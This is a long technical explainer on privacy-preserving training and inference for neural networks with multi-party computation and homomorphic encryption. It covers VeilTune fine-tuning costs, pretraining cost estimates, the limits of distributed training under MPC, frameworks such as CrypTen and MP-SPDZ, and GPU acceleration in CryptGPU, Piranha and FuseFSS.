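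The parties handle small numbers separately, by multiplying the loss by 256 before the backward pass and dividing the gradient by 256 afterwards. This cuts the gradient's error from 16% to 0.5%. For Adam, they multiply g and ε by 8,192. In the earlier example, a gradient of 0.001 then adds about 0.07 to v instead of a billionth. The update doesn't change, because it divides m by the square root of v and the factor cancels.

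**Skipping corrupted steps in secret.** Exact truncation would prevent failures but would add messages to every product. Xie and colleagues accept the failures and discard the steps they spoil. Normal gradient entries are around 1 or smaller, while a truncation failure typically produces entries of around 10 million. The parties compare every entry with 10 and combine the results into one secret bit o, which is 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it isn't. They then replace each stored number s with

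s + o·(s′ − s)

where s′ is the value after the update. If o is 1, the result is s′. If o is 0, s stays as it was. Neither party learns which steps the protocol skipped.

The parties skipped about 10% of the steps on SST-2, where sentences averaged 17 tokens, and half on Yelp, where reviews averaged 100. Skipping these steps hardly affected accuracy, but on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, keeping 38 corrupted steps lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

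### What VeilTune costs

Xie and colleagues used two servers with an A100 graphics processor each, connected at 3 gigabits per second with a round-trip delay of 0.8 milliseconds. One step on 32 SST-2 sentences broke down as follows:

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Traffic per party (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: matrix products | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Forward: softmax | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Forward: GELU | 26.5 | 15.3 |
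| Forward: LayerNorm | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Backward pass | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Adam and skipping | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Whole step, including the loss | 59.6 | 25.9 |

With 16 examples for each of two classes, the whole training set fits into one batch. A run has 150 such steps, so the parties exchange about 120 GB for every sentence in the training set. This is how the run compares with the others on SST-2:

| Method | Time (hours) | Traffic (TB) | Accuracy |
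|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 65.9 | 67.4 | 85.4% |
| SecP-Tuning | 8.8 | 14.2 | 88.1% |
| VeilTune | 2.5 | 3.9 | 86.4% |

The figures in the first two rows come from Luo and colleagues, who used their own machines with the same type of processor and network settings. Much of VeilTune's advantage comes from training and hiding fewer weights. Full fine-tuning changes and hides all the weights in 24 layers, while VeilTune trains small adapters in eight layers. VeilTune's original weights are public, so a company that wants to keep its model secret couldn't use it in this form.

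The times also assume a trusted dealer and semi-honest parties, and exclude preprocessing. The dealer's material adds 6.8 GB per step, or about 1 TB for the run. Over a 200 Mbps connection with a 40 ms delay, the run takes 27.7 hours, or more than five days on Yelp's longer texts. The protocol also does not limit what the provider can work out about the examples from the finished adapter.

VeilTune came within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training on four tasks and was on average 5.3 points more accurate than SecP-Tuning. Back-propagation accounts for less than half of that advantage. When Xie and colleagues trained VeilTune's adapter in ordinary software with SecP-Tuning's search method, it was 4.8 points more accurate than SecP-Tuning, and back-propagation added another 1.5.

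Back-propagation reduces the number of training steps. The adapter came within a point of its final accuracy in 58 steps using back-propagation with Adam, but needed 929 with another method that uses only forward passes. Under MPC, the forward-only method would have required about 24 times as much traffic. The backward pass in VeilTune requires much less traffic than the forward pass, so there is little reason to avoid it when most of the weights are public and fixed.

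### Fine-tuning with homomorphic encryption

With HE, one server can train on the client's encrypted examples while the client is offline. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, did this for a BERT-style network with only two layers. For one pass through CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, they report 67.1 hours with their baseline, which used a normal softmax and trained all the weights, and 16.5 hours with their own method. For the full SST-2 training set, the times were 529 and 130 hours. All runs used eight graphics processors.

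Their method also uses LoRA, which mainly saves memory in ordinary training but here saves time. The weights that LoRA leaves fixed can stay unencrypted, and multiplying encrypted data by an unencrypted matrix took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.26 seconds for an encrypted one. Having fewer weights to update cut the optimiser's time from 253 to 10 seconds per step. Rho and colleagues also replaced softmax with a function that needs no division and no search for the largest score. Accuracy on SST-2 was 81.9%, compared with 89.9% for ordinary full fine-tuning.

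In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept this network design and reorganised the encrypted computation. One step on 16 texts took 651 seconds on a single H200, a newer graphics processor. Their reimplementation of the 2024 method took 5,238 seconds on the same hardware. About 60% of the 651 seconds went on bootstrapping, which refreshes encrypted numbers before accumulated noise makes them unreadable.

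HE has become a serious rival to MPC in inference. For training, the two can be roughly compared by how many tokens, including padding, pass through one layer per second. Zhang and colleagues, using HE, process about six, while VeilTune, using MPC, processes 73 with wider layers. But on the slower connection, VeilTune's rate falls to between six and seven. HE is therefore competitive when the parties are far apart, though none of these experiments went beyond two layers.

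*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fine-tune a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the data owner involved throughout. The owner directs the training, and remote machines run the computations that use the original weights, working on encrypted data. Frery and colleagues report that training converges with number formats suited to homomorphic encryption, and give separate timings for the encrypted computations.

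### What would pretraining cost?

Language models first learn from trillions of tokens of general text, a stage called pretraining. VeilTune's traffic allows a rough estimate of what this would take under MPC. **The estimate is the author's own and not a published result.**

25.9 GB ÷ (32 sentences × 17 tokens) ≈ 48 MB per token
48 MB × 1 trillion tokens ≈ 48 exabytes, or 48 million TB
48 exabytes ÷ 50 GB per second ≈ 30 years

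A 400-gigabit link can carry 50 gigabytes per second, over a hundred times more than the link in the experiment. At the speed Xie and colleagues measured, a trillion tokens would take about 3,500 years. The three other tasks give 40 to 52 MB per token, so the starting figure doesn't depend much on the choice of SST-2.

The estimate could be too high for several reasons. The traffic figure seems to include both sent and received data, since 25.9 GB in 664 seconds is more than a 200-megabit link can carry in one direction. Training over a link that carries 400 gigabits each way would then take only 15 years. The parties could also use many links at once. And because a new network doesn't have to imitate an existing one, its designers could replace GELU, which accounts for 59% of the traffic, with a function that requires less communication.

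Other omissions make the estimate too low. The parties ran only eight of the 24 layers under MPC, so including them all would roughly triple the traffic. Preprocessing adds another quarter. In pretraining, the weights are also secret and all of them change. VeilTune's update takes about 25 KB of traffic for each trained parameter, mostly for the 41 comparisons. For a model with about 355 million weights, that comes to about 9 TB per step. With a batch of a million tokens, this would add about 9 MB per token, though a simpler optimiser would need less.

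Skipping bad steps would no longer work either. The proportions that Xie and colleagues report imply roughly one truncation failure for every 3,500 to 5,000 tokens, so a batch of a million tokens would contain at least 200 failures. The parties would have to check small groups of texts separately or accept the overhead of exact truncation.

Longer texts could matter most, because the work in softmax grows with the square of their length. Luo and colleagues measured 971 GB of traffic per step for full fine-tuning on 512 tokens. The traffic of the forward pass suggests that the step covered a single text. If so, it used 1.9 GB per token, about 40 times the figure in the estimate.

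## Why can MPC frameworks not simply plug into distributed training?

Engineers pretrain large language models by dividing the work among thousands of processors. Vepakomma and colleagues wanted to connect MPC frameworks with this kind of distributed training in 2018. Many distributed training methods work on secret shares, as long as each party uses them within its own cluster. But they do not reduce the traffic between the parties, which often takes up most of the running time.

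### How engineers divide up training

In data parallelism, every processor has a full copy of the network and works on a different part of the batch. The processors then average their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. They compute the average with all-reduce, an operation in which every processor contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. If four processors have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the same weight, each of them receives 12 and divides it by four.

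Sending all the lists to one processor would overload its connection. A common method arranges the processors in a ring and cuts each list into one piece per processor. Each processor passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After one trip around the ring, every piece is a complete sum, and a second trip distributes the sums to every processor. With N processors, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its list, which is less than twice the list's size however many processors take part.

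Basic data parallelism works only if the whole network fits on each processor. Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices instead. If one processor has the first half of the inputs, x₁, with the matching rows of weights, W₁, and another has x₂ and W₂, then

xW = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

and an all-reduce adds the two partial products. A transformer layer typically needs two of these all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The processors can do little else until each one finishes, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a single server, where the links are fastest.

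Pipeline parallelism gives each group of processors a few consecutive layers. Activations travel forward from one group to the next, and gradients travel back. Engineers cut the batch into small pieces so that the later layers can work on one piece while the earlier layers work on the next. Only neighbouring groups communicate, so slower links between servers are good enough. Large training runs combine all three methods.

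### Where MPC differs

When processors can all be trusted with the data, eight of them can each do an eighth of the work. MPC parties can't divide the work this way, because each has only random-looking shares of every number and must carry out the whole computation on them. Additional parties make collusion harder but slow the computation down. In CrypTen, for example, the parties add up their shares in pairs during a comparison, so going from four parties to five adds rounds to every ReLU.

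Ordinary training can also do without a slow or broken machine. Vepakomma and colleagues describe a method with backup workers, in which the update uses the first N gradients to arrive and ignores the rest. With additive shares, the parties need every share to recover a secret, so each round has to wait for the slowest party and a single failure stops the run. The parties can save their shares regularly to avoid starting over, but they can't continue without the missing party. In a scheme like PUMA's, any two of the three servers hold all the shares between them, so they can still recover a secret if the third fails.

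**Traffic.** Data parallelism needs one all-reduce of the gradients per step. For a network with 355 million weights, such as RoBERTa-large, the gradient takes up about 0.7 GB in a 16-bit format, and eight processors send about 10 GB between them. With a million tokens per batch, that is 10 KB per token. VeilTune's traffic was about 48 MB per token, nearly 5,000 times as much, although only a third of the network ran under MPC. (The difference is much smaller for tiny batches, because the gradient is the same size however few tokens there are.)

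MPC also makes it harder to overlap communication with computation. In ordinary training, the processors can send the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of the earlier ones. Under MPC, the parties often have to exchange messages to open a number before they can start the next operation. When Knott and colleagues timed a speech recognition network with eight parties, each with its own graphics processor in the same machine, communication still took 63% of the time.

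Larger batches reduce the waiting per example, because the number of rounds is the same for one example as for many, but they do less to reduce the volume of data. In two image networks, Knott and colleagues found that larger batches didn't reduce the traffic per image, because nearly all of it came from activations. Larger batches also ran into a memory limit, because the circuit that CrypTen uses to add shares in a comparison takes a lot of memory. When the graphics processor ran out, the software switched to a circuit that needed more rounds.

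**Links.** You and colleagues list a bandwidth of 450 GB per second for H100 graphics processors in one server, and 15.8 to 63 GB per second for consumer models. Between servers, Knott and colleagues gave 25 GB per second for InfiniBand, a network used in large clusters, in 2021. A modern 400-gigabit connection carries 50. MPC parties in different places have far less. Besides LeNet, Seo and colleagues ran ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, on their three rented machines:

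| Location of the three parties | Round-trip delay (ms) | Bandwidth (gigabits per second) | Time for one image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zone in Stockholm | 0.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.2 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6–32 | 0.9–2.7 | 44 |
| Stockholm and Seoul | 250 | 0.12 | 310 |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170–295 | 0.095–0.18 | 366 |

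The Stockholm–Seoul connection had about 1/30,000 of the bandwidth between two H100s. The machines it linked were very small, with two virtual processors and 1 GB of memory, and larger ones get faster connections. The delay is harder to reduce. Light in a glass fibre takes about 75 milliseconds to travel from Stockholm to Seoul and back, so even a perfect cable would remove only about two thirds of the wait.

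The parties could put their machines in the same data centre, but if one company operates all of them, it could in principle read and combine the shares. CrypTen's own benchmarks have the same problem, because all the parties ran on one machine. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that this is faster than using separate machines, but think it still gives a good sense of CrypTen's performance. The results from Seo and colleagues suggest that it does not when the parties are on different continents.

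The communication software is also designed for a single network. Gloo, one of the two messaging libraries CrypTen uses, requires all machines to be able to reach each other at private addresses. Seo and colleagues had to set up special links between their cloud networks before Gloo would work across regions.

Ordinary training tolerates rounding, so engineers store most activations and gradients as floating-point numbers of 16 bits or fewer. MPC shares must be stored exactly, because the rounding error in a share can be larger than the secret itself. Suppose the secret is 7 and the shares are 8,134,592,817 and −8,134,592,810. A format that keeps three significant digits would round them to 8.13 billion and −8.13 billion, which sum to 0. MPC software therefore mostly uses 64-bit integers, which take four times as much space as 16-bit numbers. Graphics processors also have no fast circuits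 for multiplying large matrices of 64-bit integers.

Engineers can also reduce traffic in ordinary training by compressing gradients, for example by sending only the largest entries. MPC shares can't be compressed because they look random. The parties could find the largest entries under MPC, but that would take a great many comparisons, and they would also have to hide which entries they chose.

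Engineers who train an ordinary network watch the loss, check for activations that have grown too large, and inspect the data when something looks wrong. Under MPC, as Knott and colleagues point out, no one can see an activation, or even the network's output, unless all parties agree to reveal it. This makes it harder to explain the network's decisions or detect bad training data that someone has planted. The parties could agree to reveal the loss after every step, since an average over a large batch discloses little about any one example, but revealing activations would disclose far more.

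Cleaning and combining the data before training is a similar problem. In ordinary projects, developers use separate programs for this and join them with a few lines of code. Knott and colleagues write that real uses of MPC need a platform that keeps the data private from the first database query to the finished model, which they did not build.

### Was the software missing?

Knott and colleagues instead blamed the low use of MPC in machine learning on a lack of software that machine-learning researchers could use without a background in cryptography. Facebook AI (2019) had made the same case when it launched CrypTen, writing that powerful, easy-to-use machine-learning frameworks "don't work effectively with encrypted data".

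Most MPC software at the time consisted of compilers for special-purpose languages. A well-known example is MP-SPDZ, a general framework from the Australian research agency CSIRO. Keller, in *MP-SPDZ*, describes 30 variants of MPC protocols that all work with the same programs, and cites an estimate of 750 person-hours for trying out eleven MPC frameworks. According to MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started*, the user writes a program in Python, and a compiler translates it into simple instructions, arranged to keep the number of communication rounds low. A separate program then carries out these instructions for each party. Secret data enter only at this second stage, so the variables for secrets are empty placeholders while the Python code runs.

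Knott and colleagues objected that compilers like these slow down development and make errors harder to find. They also wrote that most MPC frameworks worked with single numbers instead of tensors (the arrays that neural networks use) and lacked automatic differentiation. Automatic differentiation records the operations of the forward pass and derives the backward pass from them, so researchers don't have to work out gradients by hand.

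CrypTen's basic object, the CrypTensor, has the same functions as a PyTorch tensor but contains a party's shares. Researchers can import a trained PyTorch network, encrypt it and run it in a few lines. The same training loop can work with either kind of tensor, so they can test a program on unprotected data first. All the parties run the same script, and a number in it identifies the party that supplies each input. CrypTen carries out each operation immediately, as PyTorch does, which makes debugging easier but gives up some compiler optimisations.

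CrypTen exchanges messages through Gloo and NCCL, two libraries that PyTorch also uses for distributed training. This works because opening a secret is an all-reduce, in which every party contributes its share and receives the sum. But CrypTen treats each process in these libraries as a separate party, and in the published tests each party had only one GPU. The libraries therefore connect the parties but don't speed up any party's own computation.

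### What became of the frameworks

Researchers have used CrypTen widely. *SecFormer*, *SecP-Tuning* and *LRD-MPC* all report measurements made with it. Lin (2021) mentions in *ELI5*, an introduction for developers, that Facebook's own researchers used it for private contextual bandits, models that learn from feedback which option to offer. But CrypTen has not become a product, and its package page describes the software as "currently not production ready". The page still specifies Python 3.7, which lost official support in 2023. Knott and colleagues released the latest version, 0.4.1, in December 2022. ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded the last change to the code in October 2024, with 89 issues open.

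This history supports only part of the argument about missing software. Easier tools seem to have led to more research, but not to much commercial use. The test is imperfect, because no company could safely build a service on a framework whose own developers consider it unready. Still, slowness is a simpler explanation for the limited commercial use. In their own tests of text and speech networks, Knott and colleagues found CrypTen roughly 300 to 1,000 times slower than PyTorch.

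TF Encrypted brings secure computation to TensorFlow, as CrypTen does to PyTorch. SourcePulse's *tf-encrypted* describes an interface close to TensorFlow's own, with both MPC and HE underneath. The project's changelog, published by the package-checking company Safety CLI, shows that users can train a network with the standard commands of Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, and lists 0.9.1 as the newest version. According to ecosyste.ms' *TF Encrypted Website*, the code for the project's website last changed in January 2023. This suggests the project has slowed down, although it is weak evidence about the software itself.

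SecretFlow-SPU, from the Chinese company Ant Group, combines a machine-learning interface with a compiler. A researcher writes an ordinary program in a framework such as JAX. The framework's compiler turns the program into a list of basic tensor operations, and SPU translates these into MPC operations. The compiler receives the whole program, so it can reorganise the work before anything runs. PUMA and BumbleBee, two of the systems that ran models with seven billion parameters, are built on SPU.

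MP-SPDZ is clearly still maintained. Its *Releases* page lists a December 2025 version that added functions for running BERT, and earlier versions that can import PyTorch networks. The documentation covers version 0.4.3 and mentions tests with a compiler from 2026. But MP-SPDZ is mainly meant for comparing protocols, and the documentation warns that the code has not had the security review that critical software needs. This matters because, according to the release notes, the developers have had to fix missing checks against cheating parties and a flaw that let someone cause memory errors from another machine.

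### Giving each party a cluster

A party can use many processors. Suppose A and B each have eight graphics processors and hold shares of a network's weights. They divide the batch into eight parts, and each of A's processors works with one of B's on a different part. Each pair runs the usual two-party protocol and ends up with shares of the gradient for its part.

The processors must then add up the eight gradients. Ordinary distributed training works for this step because adding shares requires no messages between A and B. A's processors add up their shares of the eight gradients, B's add up theirs, and the two results are shares of the correct total. NCCL can do this with 64-bit integers, which wrap around as shares modulo 2⁶⁴ require.

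Tensor parallelism works for the same reason. Each pair computes shares of one partial product, and an all-reduce inside each party adds the shares. In pipeline parallelism, each party passes its shares of the activations from one of its own processors to the next. The weights need to cross between the parties only once per step, because each pair opens an eighth of the masked weights and the processors then copy the opened numbers to one another within their own cluster.

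Everything else still has to cross:

| Traffic | Route |
|---|---|
| Adding up shares of gradients | Inside each party |
| Adding up partial matrix products | Inside each party |
| Passing activations between groups of layers | Inside each party |
| Opening masked weights and activations | Between the parties |
| Comparisons, GELU, softmax and LayerNorm | Between the parties |
| Inverse square roots in Adam | Between the parties |

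The amount of traffic between the parties depends on the network and the batch, and is the same whether each party has one processor or a thousand. If each party has N processors, the earlier formula for running time becomes roughly:

time ≈ local computation ÷ N + rounds × network delay + bytes sent ÷ bandwidth

Only the first term shrinks. VeilTune's training step gives an idea of the effect. It took 59.6 seconds and 25.9 GB over a link of 3 gigabits per second. If half of that data went in each direction, the transfer alone took at least 35 seconds, leaving about 25 for computation and waiting. **The times below are calculated from these figures, not measured:**

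| Processors per party | Link (gigabits per second) | Time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 60 |
| 8 | 3 | 38 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 35 |
| 8 | 24 | 7.5 |

Using eight times as many processors makes the step only 1.6 times faster, unless the link also becomes eight times faster. Even 1.6 is optimistic, because it assumes that all of the remaining 25 seconds can be divided by eight, when some of that time is spent waiting for communication rounds, which extra processors don't shorten.

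Adding processors helps more when delay is the problem. While one pair waits for a message, other pairs can use the link, so the parties finish more examples per hour even though each example takes as long as before. The gain could be large for distant parties with spare bandwidth, but it requires a large batch and wouldn't speed up the reply to a single query.

A few MPC systems do use several processors or machines per party. GraphSC, described earlier, divided its graph computations among seven machines. MP-SPDZ's *Multinode Computation Example* explains how to do this in a general framework. Each party's main machine splits the party's shares among its workers. Workers with the same number in different parties then run the protocol together and return their results to their main machines. The example squares a list of numbers using three parties with four workers each.

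Squaring a list is an easy case because no worker needs another's results. For a neural network, the programmer would have to write all the exchanges between workers, which PyTorch provides ready-made. The main machine would also become a bottleneck, since the design in the guide routes all data through it instead of passing data between workers in a ring. Sigma and VeilTune, which have some of the best results for inference and training, used one graphics processor per party.

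### Many processors with homomorphic encryption

HE avoids the problem because one server does all the computing. Its processors belong to one owner and see only encrypted data, so they can exchange whatever they like over the fastest links available. TurboFHE, from You and colleagues, shows how far automation can go in this setting. It runs encrypted inference on several graphics processors without requiring the programmer to decide how to divide the work:

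1. The programmer describes the encrypted computation in Python, without mentioning the number of processors.
2. TurboFHE measures how long each operation takes on the available hardware, and how long it takes to move data between each pair of processors.
3. A planner divides the computation into tasks and assigns them to processors. It can give whole encrypted numbers to different processors or split a single one among several.
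4. It simulates the most promising plans, then compiles and times the best few and keeps the fastest.

The planner often has to choose between repeating work and moving data. In one attention step, for example, two processors need the same 64 encrypted intermediate results. Each can compute all 64, or one can compute them and send them to the other. The right choice depends on the speed of the link between them. The planner's search took about three minutes for eight processors.

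You et al. compared TurboFHE with Cerium, an earlier framework in which experts write the plan by hand. On one layer of Llama-3-8B with eight processors, TurboFHE was 10% faster on H100s and 24% faster on cheaper processors. Cerium was slower partly because it sent results to all eight processors, including those that didn't need them, and left one waiting 54% of the time. TurboFHE's processors waited 11 to 23% of the time.

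Even inside a single server, slow links between processors limited the benefit of adding more. With a fixed plan in Cerium, bootstrapping became slower when You and colleagues went from four consumer processors to eight, because communication took more time than the extra processors saved. On a model with a 15.8 GB-per-second link, TurboFHE's planner used only one of the eight processors for bootstrapping. That link is more than 25 times faster than the best connection that Seo and colleagues measured between MPC parties. On all of Llama-3-8B, eight H100s were only 3.7 times faster than one, partly because the network contains long chains of bootstraps that must run one after another.

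A similar planner would be useful for MPC, but it couldn't assign work as freely as TurboFHE, which can move a task to any idle processor. It could move A's work only to another of A's processors, because B would need A's shares to do the work, and those would reveal the secrets.

### How much of the gap is engineering?

Some of the missing pieces are ordinary software and require no new cryptography. No widely used MPC framework is as convenient as PyTorch and also spreads each party's work across a cluster automatically, and the tools for debugging and preparing data are poor. The all-reduce on shares already works, and TurboFHE shows that a program can plan the division of work by itself.

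Such improvements bring modest gains compared with the slowdown. Keller, in *How To Scale Multi-Party Computation*, balanced the number of rounds against memory use in MP-SPDZ's compiler and made a simple example four times faster. He also reports a tenfold improvement in either time or memory over other frameworks based on secret sharing. By comparison, CrypTen was hundreds of times slower than PyTorch even with all parties on one machine. Some of that slowdown comes from software, because the integer arithmetic runs far below the speed of the hardware.

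Part of the problem comes from the MPC protocols themselves, which require the parties to exchange messages. A better framework can combine these messages and overlap them with computation, but it can't remove them. Cryptographers can reduce them by changing the protocol, as they did with function secret sharing and homomorphic encryption. The limits therefore apply to particular protocols, and a better one may be found.

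More spending can partly solve the bandwidth problem. The earlier estimate for pretraining on a trillion tokens was 30 years over one 400-gigabit link. About 360 such links would cut that to a month if the processors kept up. Clusters for training language models often have one connection of that speed for every graphics processor, so 360 links would not be unusual inside a data centre. Reserving that much capacity between two data centres under separate control for a single training run would be extraordinary.

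## How much do graphics processors help?

Graphics processors (GPUs) have run single operations on shares up to about 170 times faster than ordinary processors. The gain for a whole network is smaller, because a GPU does not speed up communication between the parties. In a November 2026 system built for GPUs, communication takes about 90% of the time when the parties process large batches.

### Multiplying integers with floating-point circuits

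The fastest circuits in a GPU multiply matrices of short floating-point numbers or 8-bit integers, not the 64-bit integers that MPC software uses for shares. PyTorch can't multiply matrices of 64-bit integers on a GPU.

Shorter shares would be easier to multiply, but deep networks need the precision of longer ones. In *CryptGPU* (2021), Tan, Knott and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, needs at least 15 fractional bits to keep the average error in its outputs below 1%. Multiplying two numbers with 15 fractional bits gives a product with 30, which would leave only two bits of a 32-bit integer for the sign and the whole number.

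GPUs can also calculate with 64-bit floating-point numbers, but these represent every integer exactly only up to 2⁵³. Most shares are larger than that and have to stay exact, so Tan and colleagues split each share into four 16-bit pieces, multiply the pieces in floating point and combine the results. CrypTen uses the same method.

It works like long multiplication. Suppose the parties calculate modulo 10,000 and want 3,127 × 4,258. Multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other would take 16 products, but they need only ten:

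| Products of digits | Sum | Place value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×8 | 56 | 1 | 56 |
| 7×5 + 2×8 | 51 | 10 | 510 |
| 7×2 + 2×5 + 1×8 | 32 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 7×4 + 2×2 + 1×5 + 3×8 | 61 | 1,000 | 61,000 |

The total is 64,766, or 4,766 modulo 10,000. The full product, 13,314,766, ends in the same four digits because the other six products, such as 3 × 4 in the thousands places, are all multiples of 10,000.

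In the real method, each "digit" is a 16-bit piece, and the number a is a₀ + 2¹⁶a₁ + 2³²a₂ + 2⁴⁸a₃. Multiplying aᵢ by bⱼ gives a term with the place value 2¹⁶⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾. If i + j is 4 or more, the term is a multiple of 2⁶⁴ and disappears. That leaves 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 products:

ab = Σ aᵢbⱼ · 2¹⁶⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾ modulo 2⁶⁴, for all i + j ≤ 3

The same formula works for matrices, with ten matrix products in place of one. Each product of two pieces is below 2³², so the GPU can add about two million of them before the sum reaches 2⁵³, and even wide layers add only thousands.

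With three 22-bit pieces, six products are enough, because a term with i + j = 3 has the place value 2⁶⁶. But each product can now reach 2⁴⁴, so the GPU can add only about 500 of them exactly. Tan and colleagues put the limit at around 256 and rejected this version for large networks. Knott and colleagues use it in CrypTen where the range allows. In BERT-Base, each attention score is a sum of 64 products, which is short enough. Multiplying by a weight matrix involves sums of at least 768 products, so it needs four pieces.

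Ten products don't necessarily take ten times as long, because the GPU can compute them in parallel. Tan and colleagues found that splitting the numbers made a convolution about twice as slow for small inputs and nine times as slow for pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Splitting also takes more memory, which limits the batch size in training. GPUs multiply 64-bit floating-point numbers much more slowly than the 16-bit ones that ordinary deep learning uses.

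### CryptGPU and Piranha

CryptGPU runs on three servers and splits secrets in the same way as PUMA, so it needs no Beaver triples or separate preprocessing phase. Earlier systems used GPUs for matrix products but moved the data back to the main processor for ReLU. CryptGPU keeps everything on the GPU, which limited the choice of protocols. Garbled circuits run poorly on GPUs, and reducing numbers modulo a prime took 40 times as long as adding them, so Tan and colleagues used secret sharing modulo a power of two.

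One study timed single operations on three machines in one data centre, including the time spent sending messages between them. A convolution on a large image took 23.9 seconds on ordinary processors and 0.14 seconds on GPUs. For a small image, the GPUs were only ten times faster. ReLU on 32 million numbers took 149 seconds on ordinary processors and 16.3 seconds on GPUs, which is about nine times faster.

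For whole networks, Tan and colleagues compared CryptGPU with Falcon, which runs on ordinary processors. This is how long one training step took for AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on 128 small photographs:

| Part of the step | Falcon (seconds) | CryptGPU (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions and matrix products | 402.5 | 5.6 |
| Pooling (shrinking the image) | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| ReLU | 1.9 | 4.2 |
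| Softmax | not included | 1.0 |
| Whole step | 415.7 | 11.3 |

CryptGPU ran the linear part 72 times faster than Falcon and the whole training step 37 times faster. Tan and colleagues estimate that this would cut a full training run from about 375 days to 10. The hardware accounts for only part of the gain, since the two systems use different protocols and CryptGPU uses a simpler form of pooling. Falcon's ReLU was faster even without a GPU, and Falcon sent a third as much data. The linear part takes half of CryptGPU's time, so speeding it up further could at most double the overall speed. Ordinary PyTorch needed about 0.01 seconds for the same step.

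Small computations can be slower on a GPU. Falcon ran LeNet on one image in 0.04 seconds without a GPU, while CryptGPU took 0.38 seconds. GPUs are much more efficient when they process images in batches. CryptGPU took 0.91 seconds to classify one small photograph with AlexNet and 1.09 seconds to classify 64.

Knott and colleagues report that a speech recognition network in CrypTen ran 10 to 100 times faster on GPUs than on CPUs. The comparison favours the GPUs because the researchers limited each CPU to one thread. Calculation took most of the time on the CPUs, while communication took most of it on the GPUs.

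Watson, Wagh and Popa (2022), in *Piranha*, avoided floating point by writing their own GPU routines for integers. Piranha has three layers: the lowest does the integer arithmetic, the middle contains the MPC protocol, and the top describes the neural network. A cryptographer can therefore add a protocol without knowing how to program a GPU. Watson and colleagues added SecureML, Falcon and a four-party protocol, and training was 16 to 48 times faster than with the same protocols on ordinary processors. This is a better test of the hardware than the comparison between CryptGPU and Falcon, because the protocols are the same on both sides. Piranha trained a version of VGG, a larger image network, from start to finish in a little over a day.

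The next large gain came from sending less data. *Orca* (2024) reports CIFAR-10 training 26 times faster than Piranha's, with 98 times less communication. Both systems use GPUs, but Orca replaces Piranha's comparisons with function secret sharing.

### FuseFSS: faster nonlinear functions

In Sigma, each nonlinear function has its own hand-written protocol, with separate comparisons and keys. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, replaced these protocols with the output of a compiler. The programmer describes a function such as GELU as a list of intervals with a simple polynomial for each. The two parties then compute it as follows:

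1. They open the masked input x + r.
2. They evaluate one set of keys to get shares of the answers to all the comparisons that the function needs.
3. They evaluate a second set to get shares of the coefficients of the right polynomial, without learning which interval x is in.
4. They compute the polynomial on shares, using Beaver triples.

The mask shifts the intervals, and sometimes one wraps around the modulus and splits in two. The number of pieces would reveal something about the mask, so the compiler always pads the list of intervals to the same length. In one test, padding raised the time for a GELU step from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

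Ma and colleagues ran both systems on the same GPUs, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, with one for each party. These are their results for a 128-token query to BERT-Base:

| | Sigma | FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (seconds) | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| Sending and receiving (seconds) | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Total online time (seconds) | 1.61 | 1.15 |
| Traffic per party (GB) | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Key size (GB) | 18.1 | 13.7 |
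| Key generation (seconds) | 1.32 | 1.08 |

GELU became five times faster, but computation as a whole became only 1.3 times faster, and total online time fell by a factor of 1.4. The gain is smaller for larger models, where matrix products take up a larger share of the time. For LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, the online time fell from 10.9 to 8.9 seconds and the keys shrank from 146 to 134 GB.

In these measurements, computation takes 89% of FuseFSS's online time, which seems to contradict the results from CrypTen. The explanation is the connection. To exchange 0.89 GB in each direction in 0.13 seconds, the parties need more than 50 gigabits per second each way, so they were probably in the same machine. Ma and colleagues also estimated the total time for two slower connections. **The totals in the last two rows are their projections, and the breakdown follows from their formula:**

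| Connection | Computation (s) | Sending data (s) | Waiting for rounds (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.0 | 0.1 (including waiting) | – | 1.15 |
| 8 gigabits per second, 0.5 ms delay | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 3.2 gigabits per second, 4 ms delay | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.9 |

On the slowest connection, the GPUs work for only a tenth of the time, and FuseFSS's advantage over Sigma shrinks from 40% to 12%. The formula may overestimate the time spent transferring data, because it assumes that each party does not send and receive at the same time. But the projected connections are also fast for parties that are far apart. The figures imply about 1,100 rounds, which would take over four and a half minutes at the 250-millisecond delay between Stockholm and Seoul.

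None of these times includes preprocessing. Delivering the 13.7 GB of keys at 8 gigabits per second would take about 14 seconds, four times as long as answering the query.

### Predicting which drugs bind to a protein

*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* describes the winning entry in a 2026 competition for fast two-party inference on GPUs. The entry predicts how strongly a drug company's candidate molecule binds to a protein, without revealing the molecule. Because the protein and the network's weights are public, each server can compute all the matrix products and convolutions locally, with the ten-product method. The servers communicate only for comparisons, which they compute with function secret sharing.

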